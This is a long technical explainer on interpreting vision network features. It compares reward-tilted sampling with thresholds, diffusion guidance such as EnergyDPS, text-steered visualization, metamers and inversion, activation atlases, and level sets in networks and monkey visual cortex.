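Each image's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. The number β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is standard in work that steers image generators towards a reward, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out.

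To see why the tilt is the closest, call it t and compare it with any other distribution q. Since log(t(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) − log Z, the divergence splits into

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖t) + β · (average score under q) − log Z.

If the average score must be at least m, the last two terms add up to at least βm − log Z. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q equals t, so no other distribution can do better than t. The average score rises with β, so a simple numerical search finds the β that gives the required average.

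Suppose natural images come in three kinds: unrelated pictures, tennis courts and close-ups of tennis balls. The table compares a threshold, which keeps only scores of at least 1, to a tilt with the same average score.

| Kind of image | Score | Natural frequency | With the threshold | With the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Court | 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Ball | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
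| Average score | | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| KL divergence from nature | | 0 | 2.30 | 1.51 |

The threshold keeps a tenth of all images, so its divergence is −log 0.10 = 2.30. For the tilt, exp(β) is 11. Multiplying the natural frequencies by 1, 11 and 121 gives 0.90, 0.99 and 1.21, and dividing these by their sum, 3.10, gives the frequencies in the table. The divergence is 1.1 · log 11 − log 3.10 = 1.51. The tilt is closer to the natural distribution, but 29 per cent of its samples do not activate the concept at all.

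### Images close to the threshold

Zhou and colleagues define boundary mass as the share of images passing a threshold m that score less than m + δ, where δ is a small margin. It measures how many of these images only just pass. Rare concepts tend to have a high boundary mass, because the number of images usually falls quickly as the score rises. In the tennis example, 90 per cent of the images that pass the threshold have the lowest passing score, compared with only 45 per cent of the tilted images that score at least 1.

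They also object that the threshold is unstable. When it rises, some images vanish from the selection, and the KL divergence of the old selection from the new one is infinite. The divergence is infinite even if very few images vanish, so it doesn't show how much the selection changed. If 1 per cent of the selected images vanish, the divergence in the opposite direction is only 0.01. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images, is also 0.01.

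Zhou and colleagues measured both effects with points in a plane instead of images. The points came from four equal clusters around a centre, and each point's score depended only on its direction from the centre. The score was 0 towards one cluster, 4 towards its two neighbours and 8 towards the opposite cluster. Zhou and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and gave the threshold and the tilt the same average score. The last column shows how far each distribution moved, in total variation distance, when the required average rose by 0.08.

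| Average score | Method | Boundary mass | Total variation from p | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.0103 | 0.203 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilt | 0.0101 | 0.150 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Threshold | 0.0140 | 0.418 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilt | 0.0104 | 0.314 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.0186 | 0.620 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilt | 0.0083 | 0.510 | 0.0187 |

The tilt does better throughout, but the boundary masses are small for both methods and almost equal at an average of 5. The test also does not cover the rare concepts that motivate the argument, since even at an average of 7 the threshold keeps 38 per cent of the points. This figure follows from the threshold's total variation from p, which equals the share of points it drops.

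If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at or above its centre, the threshold distribution moves at least π ≈ 3.1 times as fast as the tilt for the same small rise in average score. This ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises and the cases above it become rarer.

### Samples that do not activate the concept

The 29 per cent of unrelated images make the tilted samples misleading as a gallery of examples, because people assume that every picture in a gallery shows the concept, and about three in a set of ten would not. The tilt is still a sound way to show how a preference for the feature would change the mix of natural images, and the unrelated images belong in that mix.

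The problem can be worse for rare concepts with high scores. If a feature scores 10 on one image in 10,000 and 0 on all others, any distribution with an average of 5 must take half its samples from images that score 0. Zhou and colleagues measure faithfulness by the average score, which does not show how many samples score 0.

A larger β reduces the number of unrelated images but makes the rest less typical. In the tennis example, cutting unrelated images to 5 per cent requires raising exp(β) from 11 to about 37, and 76 per cent of the samples are then close-ups of balls. For a gallery, it is better to combine the two constraints by tilting the distribution and then dropping every image that scores 0. This leaves 45 per cent courts and 55 per cent balls, with an average score of 1.55 and a KL divergence of 2.93. Of all distributions in which every image scores at least 1 and the average is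 1.55, this one is the closest to the distribution of natural images. Printing the score under each picture would also help.

### Sampling the tilt with a diffusion model

Nobody can list all natural images with their probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues let a diffusion model stand in for p. Their method, EnergyDPS, changes the way such a model turns noise into an image, so that it favours images with a high concept score. It repeats the following steps until no noise is left:

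1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind the current noisy image.
2. The program takes an ordinary step towards less noise, with a small random change.
3. The studied network computes the concept score of the estimated clean image.
4. The program calculates the gradient of this score for the noisy image and moves the image along it. The size of the move is proportional to β.

Each run can end in a different image because the starting noise and the changes are random. The scheme comes from diffusion posterior sampling, a method for restoring damaged pictures. *An Empirical Study of Sampling Hyperparameters in Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (2025) describes a version in which the extra move makes the image agree more closely with a low-resolution photograph. EnergyDPS uses the concept score instead of this agreement, so it needs no new training for each feature.

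However, EnergyDPS samples the tilt only approximately. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and exact guidance depends on the average of exp(βs) over all of them. EnergyDPS uses the score of a single estimate, which is roughly a blend of those clean images. Suppose exp(β) is 11 and a noisy image is equally likely to come from a clean image that scores 0 or one that scores 2. The correct average is (1 + 121)/2 = 61. If the blend of the two scores 1, EnergyDPS uses 11 instead. Zhou and colleagues prove that exact guidance would produce the tilt and present EnergyDPS as a practical substitute.

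Other researchers have found that this substitution matters. *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) notes that guidance of this kind does not sample from the intended distribution. It points to Monte Carlo methods that run many samples side by side and correct the error by reweighting them. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves that, for bell-shaped distributions, the substitution can push samples to excessively high scores and make them less realistic. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that the method underlying EnergyDPS behaves more like a search for the single most probable image than like sampling. If so, EnergyDPS has part of the weakness it was meant to fix.

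Zhou and colleagues also switch the guidance off whenever the score passes a cap. This prevents extreme activations, but sampling no longer targets the exact tilted distribution. The samples probably cluster around the target score, with fewer unrelated images than the formula predicts.

### Results on DINOv3

The experiments used a convolutional version of DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues trained an SAE variant on one middle layer's activations for a million ImageNet photographs, keeping only the 64 strongest features at each position. A feature's score for an image was 0.3 times its highest activation at any position plus 0.7 times its average activation. The highest activation alone had tended to produce repetitive textures.

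They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, the search with fixed wave magnitudes, and with DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through text. They tuned each method to reach about the same score as the four ImageNet photographs that activated a feature most. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Four people and two AI models also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly four images per feature shared a concept, without knowing which method had produced them. All figures are for 100 random features, and higher is better for both quality measures and the ratings.

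| Method | Concept score | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The ratings are the best evidence. All six raters put EnergyDPS first, although one person rated it only slightly above MACO (2.90 to 2.77). The means of the four human raters' individual averages are 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. These differ slightly from the published averages in the table and reverse the order of MACO and DiffExplainer. A rating of 3 means "reasonably visible", so even EnergyDPS left many concepts less than clear.

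The quality scores depend heavily on the image generator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.479 and NRQM to 6.74. Both values are still above MACO's, although a face generator is poorly suited to showing most ImageNet concepts. So attractive pictures can score well even if they don't explain the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski point out that the field still has no accepted measure of how interpretable such images are.

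The results are also weak evidence about typical images, because all methods had to match the strongest photographs. For one feature, unguided samples had an average score of 0.001, while guided samples reached 16.17. The distance from the unguided images, measured by a statistic called KID, rose from 0.32 for a second unguided set to 29.7 at an average score of 6.17 and 64.7 at 16.17. Images at this level look realistic but are extreme. The tennis feature suggests that lower settings of EnergyDPS show more of a concept's usual range, but Zhou and colleagues present it as a single illustrative case. The raters also did not have to predict the network's response to new images, so a clear shared theme could still be the wrong one.

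### The highest-scoring photographs

The most common way to find typical images of a concept is to run the network on a collection of photographs, sort them by score and look at the top few, which requires no image generator. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for SAE features, selecting the ten photographs with the highest average activation over their patches. A language model writes an explanation of the feature, which is then tested by whether a language model can use it to predict activations in five other top photographs and five random ones. This tests whether the explanation separates strong examples from unrelated images, but it hardly tests the middle of the activation range, where the tennis feature responded to courts.

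Real photographs contain no synthesis artefacts, but if none in the collection isolates the concept, the top examples will show it together with its usual surroundings. Searching all of ImageNet took Zhou and colleagues 4,252 seconds, compared with 217 to generate an image with DiffExplainer, 96 with EnergyDPS and 48 with MACO. However, one pass through the collection can record the activations of every feature, so the time per feature falls as researchers study more of them.

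Researchers can also get typical examples from photographs by drawing them at random with weights proportional to exp(βs) instead of taking the top few. In a collection of 1,000 photographs with the frequencies of the tennis example, the ten photographs of balls would get 39 per cent of the draws, the 90 of courts 32 per cent and the 900 unrelated ones 29 per cent. This samples the tilted distribution without a diffusion model. It stops working when β is large, because the highest-scoring photographs get nearly all the weight and the draws return only the top few again. A generator is most useful at these high scores, where the collection has too few pictures.

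Adding another kind of evidence to the top photographs can also help. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* compared explanations of features in the vision part of Gemma 3, a Google model that reads both text and images. It measured how well each explanation separates images that activate a feature from other images, with 0.5 being chance. Explanations from steering scored 0.773, those from top photographs with heatmaps scored 0.857, and those from both combined scored 0.908. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has a benchmark for other combinations, in which an AI model predicts which of two new images activates a feature more. The model first sees the feature's top photographs, sometimes with its lowest-scoring ones and versions of the top photographs in which the feature is stronger or weaker.

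### Steering a generator through text

Text-to-image models can produce images beyond those in the collection. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion and searches for a prompt whose images activate a chosen unit or class. The prompt is a soft prompt, a list of numbers in the form that the text encoder uses for words, but it doesn't have to match any real word. The program adjusts these numbers as Nguyen and colleagues adjusted their generator's code, but draws new random noise at every step so that the finished prompt works for many different images. The result is a distribution, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, but it contains only images that a prompt can produce.

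For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, the prompt moved towards "flower" and the images showed flowers without bees. For "dog sled", they showed dogs, snow and trees. This is better evidence than the grass in the synthetic image of a lawn mower, because the main object is missing. If a picture without a bee strongly activates the bee class, the flowers or something else in it must be enough. In one study, 100 students rated how closely the generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, and images from an older search averaged 2.40. Pennisi and colleagues report that some searches got stuck, depending on the random start, and gave unclear images.

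*DEXTER*, by largely the same group, restricts the prompt to real words, which the language model BERT fills into a sentence, so people can read the prompt as well as look at the images. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many activated the intended class. They chose 15 classes for features that belong to the object and 15 for features that tend to accompany it.

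| Prompt | Object features | Accompanying features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| DiffExplainer's caption | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| DEXTER, several words | 87.9 | 63.0 |
| DEXTER, one word | 53.9 | 34.0 |

The search hardly improved on the class name for object features. It is useful mainly for finding the accompanying features, which a class name does not cover.

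*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) learns a soft prompt for the image generator FLUX for each channel of a classifier's last feature layer. It maximizes purity, which is the channel's highest activation divided by the length of the whole activation vector at that position. With two channels, activations of 8 and 6 give the first channel a purity of 8/10 = 0.8, while 3 and 0 give it a purity of 1. Purity therefore favors images that barely activate the other channels, even if they activate the chosen channel only weakly. A further term makes the images for one channel differ from each other.

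In a user study on ImageNet, participants used ProDG's images to choose between explanations from strongly activated classes and explanations from random classes, and they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time. However, each prompt starts from a class name and a penalty keeps it close to that start, so the participants may have recognized the class rather than the channel's concept. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail for concepts the generator has never learned.

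Zhou and colleagues expect prompts to lose the most information for SAE features that respond to fine visual patterns without names. They prove that no prompt can produce a distribution that has the required average and is closer to natural images than the tilt with that average, because prompts cover only some of the possible distributions. The proof does not show how large the loss is.

The experiments suggest that the loss depends on the kind of prompt. For one DINOv3 feature, real words scored only 1.4, while the other methods scored about 15. A soft prompt scored 16.5, above EnergyDPS's 15.8, so soft prompts can activate such features. The complaint against them is that their images often show something different from the top photographs. In a user study in *DEXTER*, participants preferred DEXTER's images for meaning and context but DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour, which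 fits the idea that words lose visual detail.

A high score alone does not show which images are typical of a concept. Zhou and colleagues gave EnergyDPS a second goal of matching a written description of a great white shark. As the match improved, the content of the images changed markedly, while the feature's score stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, while DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, so to measure what is lost by using text, researchers would have to steer the same generator once through a prompt and once directly by the score.

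## Finding different images with the same activations

The images in the shark experiment had nearly the same score for one feature. Inversion is much stricter, because the new image has to reproduce every unit's value in a layer. The method records the layer's activation pattern h(x₀) for a reference image x₀, then changes a second image x until h(x) is close to h(x₀). If x still differs from the reference, it is a metamer. The term comes from research on colour vision, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

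An exact metamer activates every unit, direction and SAE feature of that layer as much as the reference image does, so the differences between the two images have no effect on any of these detectors.

### Matching a whole layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimized

‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖² / ‖h(x₀)‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the matching error, and R is a prior that favours smooth images. If the reference pattern is (3, 4) and the new image gives (3, 3), the squared difference is 1 and the squared length of the reference pattern is 25, so the error is 1/25 = 0.04. The search starts from noise and uses gradient descent.

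They inverted every layer of a copy of AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier. Images from the convolutional layers still looked like the original photograph but were increasingly blurred. Images from the last layers contained similar parts in new arrangements, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes. The search can also match only some of the channels. AlexNet's early layers have two separate groups of channels. Images matched to one group kept mainly broad areas of colour, while those matched to the other kept fine differences in brightness.

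For the last layer, the error was 8.5 per cent of the average distance between the activation patterns of two photographs. Making the smoothness prior a hundred times weaker reduced the error to 5.3 per cent, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that images made with a much weaker prior barely resembled anything natural. Much of the natural look therefore came from the prior.

Many images can fit because an image can have far more values than a layer has units. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for networks that process graphs, and the same mathematics applies to images. The number of independent directions in which a small change to the input leaves the activations the same is the number of input values minus the rank of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every unit with respect to every input value. The rank cannot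 exceed the number of units, so a layer of 1,000 units leaves at least 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528 such directions for a 224 × 224 colour image. Setting negative totals to zero adds more, because a small change to a negative total has no effect on the unit. An early layer can have more units than the image has colour values, so it may leave few free directions or none.

### Which other layers match

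Suppose a network takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, as input and has two layers of one unit each. The first layer computes u = x₁ + x₂, and the second computes v = max(u − 1, 0).

| Image | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0 |

The second image matches the reference at the first layer, so it must also match at the second, which receives only u. The third image matches only at the second layer. In general, an exact match at one layer of a feedforward network guarantees a match at every later layer, including the final answer, but earlier layers can differ. This rule does not hold if a connection carries earlier activations around the matched layer. Many networks have such shortcuts, so researchers match activations at points where all the branches have merged.

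In practice, searches find only approximate matches, and later layers can enlarge the remaining error. If the second layer computed 50 · (u − 0.6), a difference of 0.01 in u would become 0.5. A small overall error can also include a large change in one concept. If the reference pattern has length 100 and the match is accurate to 1 per cent, the difference has length 1. A unit with the value 1 for the reference could account for that whole difference and be completely inactive for the metamer. Anyone who uses a metamer to study a particular concept should therefore measure the metamer's score for that concept as well as the error for the layer.

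### Testing metamers on people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, left out the image prior because it can hide how strange a network's metamers are. They began with faint noise and took 24,000 steps to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the reference image's activation pattern and A′ is the new image's. Noise leaves many units at zero, where they pass back no gradient, so they calculated the gradient at the matched layer as if the network did not set negative totals to zero.

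A metamer had to pass two tests to be accepted. First, on three measures of similarity, its activation pattern had to be closer to the original image's than the patterns of a million random pairs of training images were to each other. Second, the network had to assign both images to the same one of 16 categories. The correlations between the metamers' patterns and the originals' were generally close to 1.

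The experiments covered ten standard vision networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. The researchers made metamers from several layers of each network, using 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a clock or an oven. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one layer.

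For most networks, people easily recognized metamers from the early layers. Their accuracy then fell with depth, coming close to chance (about 6 per cent) at the last layers, where their mistakes also had no reliable pattern. The networks still classified these images like the originals. Results were similar for four networks that had learned without labels and for networks trained to rely more on shape, using pictures with altered textures.

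Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognizable, though those from late layers remained harder to recognize than photographs. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. A network's resistance to misleading images does not fully explain the gain. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance and recognizability were only weakly correlated (0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted misleading images equally well, but the one that blurred its activation maps before shrinking them had much more recognizable metamers than the one with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex.

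Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Those networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across networks and layers, people and other networks tended to recognize the same metamers. The researchers conclude that many of the invariances are specific to one network.

### Matching several networks at once

If that is right, an image that matches several networks should be easier to recognize, because it cannot depend on the peculiarities of only one. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this with a search that reduced the matching error for one network for ten steps, then moved on to the next, and continued for 40,000 steps. They used one group of four convolutional networks, one of three adversarially trained networks,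 and two of four transformers each. They matched layers 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the way through each network.

Both groups of convolutional networks produced late-layer images with clearly visible objects, but ordinary transformers did not. Transformers trained to withstand altered images produced natural-looking pictures, but other networks often misclassified those pictures.

Lukas and colleagues tested recognition with about 25 networks outside the group instead of with people. On average, these networks gave the expected category for 48 per cent of metamers from early layers, 55 per cent from middle layers and 42 per cent from late layers. In most previous experiments, the figure for late layers was less than 20 per cent. The low figure for early layers suggests that the test is a poor substitute for human recognition, because early metamers usually look almost like the photograph.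 Lukas and colleagues note that slight changes can make the test networks misclassify an image even when a person sees the object clearly. People and networks did agree about single-network metamers, but they may not agree about images that a search has fitted to several networks, some of which are closely related to the test networks.

The results still support the idea that combining networks removes some of their peculiarities. When a researcher is studying only one of the networks, the others act as an image prior. They steer the search towards images whose activations match the reference's in several networks, not just in the one being studied.

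### Metamers shared by a family of networks

*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) examines how far invariances extend beyond one architecture. The researchers sorted 80 networks into 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and MobileNet, and made 9,000 images, each a metamer for every network in one family. For each network, they had fitted a model that compresses its activations to 256 numbers and uses these to predict brain-scan responses in V1 or hV4, two areas of the human visual system. A metamer had to leave these predicted responses nearly the same, but not necessarily the raw activations.

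They then measured how much each image changed the predictions of every family. On their scale, an error of 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average squared difference between two unrelated photographs. The mean error was 0.087 within the family used to produce the image and 0.413 in the others. The first figure is low by design, but the second shows that images with nearly the same predictions in one family can have quite different predictions in another, though the difference is usually smaller than between unrelated photographs.

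The errors also depended on which family the metamers were made for and which family they were tested on. In one set of results for hV4, metamers made for VGG preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but metamers made for other families preserved VGG's predictions poorly. MobileNet showed the opposite pattern. Such an asymmetry arises naturally when one network makes finer distinctions than another. Suppose network A passes on both pixel values and network B passes on only their sum. Any two images that match for A also match for B, but (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) match only for B.

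The size of the families may also explain part of the result. Each prediction model passes everything through 256 numbers, so it imposes at most 256 independent conditions on an image. The eight VGG networks together can impose up to 2,048 conditions, while the single AlexNet can impose only 256. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that unequal constraints and differences in search difficulty may have contributed. They ran no tests with people, so the study shows how predictions differ between families but not which images would look right to a viewer.

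### The network's concept or an artefact of the search

An unrecognizable image is informative only if its activations match those of the original photograph. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that attempts to reconstruct images from CLIP's activations often produced a single uniform colour, whichever layer the search used. Its experiments with an image prior were unstable for CLIP, so a blank picture is more likely the result of a failed search than an image CLIP treats like the original.

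A successful match can also retain traces of the starting image. In the two-pixel network, suppose the search starts at (0.8, 0.3) and has to bring the sum down to 0.6. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so each falls by 0.25 and the search ends at (0.55, 0.05). The difference between the pixels stays at 0.5 because the unit does not depend on it. Similarly, if a layer computes only weighted sums, the search leaves the starting noise unchanged in every direction that does not affect the layer. A deep network's gradient changes during the search, so the noise in some of these directions can change, but nothing pushes the image towards a natural one.

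Leftover noise cannot explain the whole result, however. Feather and colleagues started from noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a photograph with that much noise is still easy to recognize, so the changes made by the search must have failed to form a visible object. The same search produced recognizable images for early layers and adversarially trained networks. Adding a smoothness prior for an ordinary AlexNet also helped, but less than adversarial training. The difference between networks is therefore real, and an accurate metamer proves that its network gives two very different images nearly the same pattern of activations.

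The search influences which of the many matching images it finds. Feather and colleagues point out that it may not sample them evenly, which could exaggerate or hide differences between networks. A search that starts from noise is likely to find a noisy image, even if thousands of photographs also match. A metamer is therefore a true match, but it is weak evidence of what a typical matching image looks like.

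A layer can retain information about an object even when its metamer is unrecognizable. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from activations. This network recovered colours and rough outlines from late layers and even from the final class probabilities. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) reconstructs images from activations with a modern image generator. Vision models that had no access to the studied networks or their activations produced largely the same results for the reconstructions as for the originals, including the outlines of objects.

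These findings are compatible because a trained inverter has learned what photographs look like. A late layer may give a noise image and a dog photograph the same activations while still giving other photographs different ones. The inverter's image is the better guide to how a network handles ordinary pictures, but finding out what else could produce the same response requires metamers, including the strange ones. Ono and colleagues caution that images made without a natural prior may show only how a model behaves on inputs far from its training data.

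The search can also start from the photograph instead of from noise. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) did this for human vision. It changed a reference image step by step in directions taken from a network, choosing each next step based on whether people said they could see a difference. This measures the limits of human perception directly, whereas showing people a network's metamers only tests whether they share its invariances. Stretch-and-Squeeze also searches outward from a reference image, but for single units of a network.

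### An atlas of activation patterns

Inverting one photograph at a time gives no overview of a layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built one for InceptionV1 in five steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the activations of all channels at one random position in each. This gives a million vectors, each with several hundred numbers.
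2. Lay the vectors out on a plane with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid.
4. Average the vectors in each cell.
5. Synthesize an image for each average.

The last step looks for an image whose activation vector h points in the same direction as the average v. Simply maximizing the product h · v can favour a long vector that points elsewhere. If v = (1, 0), for example, h = (3, 4) scores 3, while h = (2, 0) scores only 2 even though it points in exactly the same direction as v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the product by a power of the cosine similarity, which is 0.6 for the first vector and 1 for the second. Even with a power of 1, the scores become 1.8 and 2, so the better-aligned vector now scores higher.

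In the atlas of a middle layer, the images change gradually from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Fruit forms another area, sorted mostly by colour. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but in the last layer they merge into a single pattern that supports the class "sandbar".

The researchers also used the atlas to find image patches that might fool the network. A pattern that distinguished "great white shark" from "grey whale" looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark. They tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs each. The patches often failed, but about two in five answers changed to the intended class, which showed that the atlas had revealed real confusions.

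An average may match no natural image, or it may match a kind of image that isn't in the cell. In the layer from the background example, dogs produced the pattern (1, 0), boats (0, 1) and cars (1, 1). If a cell contains equal numbers of dogs and boats, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the same direction as the pattern for cars. The atlas would therefore show a car in a cell that contains no cars. UMAP makes such mixtures less likely by separating dissimilar vectors, but it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and cannot rule them out. Showing a few of the original photographs next to each synthetic image would expose the mistake.

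Carter and colleagues say that averaging the vectors in each grid cell may not give a result close to real activations, and that a poor choice of cell size can hide features. They also tried grouping the vectors with clustering methods such as k-means before reducing them to two dimensions. This gave averages close to clusters of real activations, but they found the resulting images harder to interpret. Because every vector comes from a photograph, the atlas also cannot show the noise-like images that produce the same activations.

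### Inverting DINOv3 embeddings

The 2026 blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* applies inversion to a small version of DINOv3 that summarizes an image in a single vector of 384 numbers, called an embedding. The search maximizes the cosine similarity between the new image's embedding and the photograph's. It uses random crops and other alterations like those in DINOv3's training, adds a total variation penalty, and produces the pixels with an untrained transformer.

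Four runs for an alpine photograph all produced mountains, snow and a lake, but the details varied. The synthetic images had stronger colours than the photographs, and objects were often misplaced or repeated. An earlier version of *Playing with Vision Embeddings* reports cosine similarities to the originals of about 0.9. This corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees and, for vectors of equal length, an error of √(2 − 2 · 0.9) ≈ 0.45 on the measure that Feather and colleagues minimized. The images are therefore loose matches, and a repeated lake may come from the search rather than from details the embedding leaves unspecified.

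The same method can visualize a direction that doesn't come from any photograph. When the vector of an SAE feature for corn kernels was added to that of a feature for triumphal arches, the search produced an arch made of corn. Adding corn and screws produced screws lying on corn. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the network ever produces the pattern for a real image, and the same is true for the averages in an atlas.

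Synthetic images for two other SAE features showed strawberries, a single large one for the first feature and a group for the second. The author tested this difference with ordinary pictures. Shrinking a strawberry lowered the first feature's activation and raised the second's, until the fruit was about 30 pixels wide. Slicing a large strawberry reduced the first feature's activation from 0.511 to 0.067, but the second's only from 0.218 to 0.160. The first feature therefore depends on the fruit being whole, which the synthetic images could only suggest.

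The evidence about number is weaker. Adding more strawberries, up to twenty, each 125 pixels wide, lowered the first feature's activation and raised the second's. But the size test suggests the picture was 224 pixels wide, and if so, that many strawberries must have overlapped heavily. The activations could then have changed because there were more strawberries or because each looked less whole. A test with smaller strawberries and space between them would separate the two explanations.

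## Where a concept ends in the space of images

Shrinking or slicing a strawberry tests a feature only on changes that a person has thought of. A search can find other changes by moving away from a unit's strongest image while keeping the score at a chosen level. The images it finds lie on the edge of the concept region for that level, so they show how much a picture can change before it stops counting as the concept. Boundary mass measures the share of passing images that only just pass, but not where the edge is.

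### Moving away from the peak at a fixed score

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, searched for such images with a generator G that turns a code z of 4,096 numbers into a picture. For each unit, they first found the strongest image I* that they could. They then chose a level c and minimized

|s(G(z)) − c| + β · D(G(z), I*).

The first term keeps the score close to c. D is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by their activations in a separate network. With β = 5, the search looks for the image at level c that most resembles I*, and with β = −5, the one that differs most from it. With β = 0, it accepts any image at that level. Wang and Ponce compared only the part of the image that influences the unit, so changes elsewhere did not affect D.

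Because the formula adds the two terms, the score can drift away from c. With β = −5, an extra 0.1 of distance outweighs an error of up to 0.5 in the score. An error of 0.5 is small for a unit whose score peaks at 20 but large for one whose score peaks at 1.

A search that starts from the code of I* should stay on the piece of the level set around that peak, while searches from random codes can end on any piece. Wang and Ponce ran both kinds of search on an adversarially trained ResNet50. They took 60 units from each of six layers and searched at 11 levels for each unit, using five combinations of starting point and β. They ran each combination 40 times at each level, for a total of 792,000 searches.

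In every layer, searches from random codes reached images further from I* than searches from the peak. Wang and Ponce conclude that level sets generally consist of separate pieces. In two middle layers, the searches from random codes reached 1.53 and 1.62 times as far on average, and the ratio was larger in later layers. They therefore describe the peaks of mid-level units as joined by mountain ridges and those of high-level units as more isolated.

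The searches from the peak also measure its shape. Suppose a unit's score near its peak is 10 − u² − 9v², where u and v are distances from the peak in two directions. The score falls to 1 at u = 3 in the first direction and at v = 1 in the second, so the farthest image at that level is three times as far from the peak as the nearest. In general, this ratio is the square root of the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, here √9 = 3.

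In the second-to-last layer, the average ratio was only 1.77, which means the curvatures differ by a factor of about 3. Almost any change to a unit's strongest image in this layer therefore lowers the score at a similar rate. The ratio was much larger for mid-level units, whose scores fall much faster under some changes than others. For these units, the strongest image is a particularly poor guide to the concept's extent, because a single picture cannot show which of its properties are free to vary.

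### Level sets in monkey visual cortex

Wang and Ponce also drew level sets for neurons in monkeys. They used electrodes to record from V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (pIT), a later visual area. In each session, a program searched for the image that made one neuron or small cluster of neurons fire most strongly. It showed the monkey a batch of pictures, measured the firing rates and used them to generate the next batch.

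When the firing rate stopped rising, the researchers laid a curved two-dimensional sheet through the codes around the peak. They showed the monkey the pictures from a regular grid on this sheet and recorded the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each picture appeared. They used these rates to draw a contour map of the neuron's responses. The analysis covered 90 such maps, each with 21 contour levels.

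At levels near a map's peak, the level set was usually one closed loop. At lower levels, it broke into several pieces or ran off the map. The level set tended to remain a single loop down to lower levels in pIT than in V1, where more maps had several peaks. The correlation between an area's place in the visual hierarchy and the lowest level with a single loop was −0.57. For units of the adversarially trained ResNet50, the correlation between depth and this level was −0.59.

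A two-dimensional map can make one region look like several, just as a cross-section through both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces of metal. The peaks on a V1 map may belong to a single ridge that runs outside the map. This would fit the network results, in which the peaks of earlier units were better connected.

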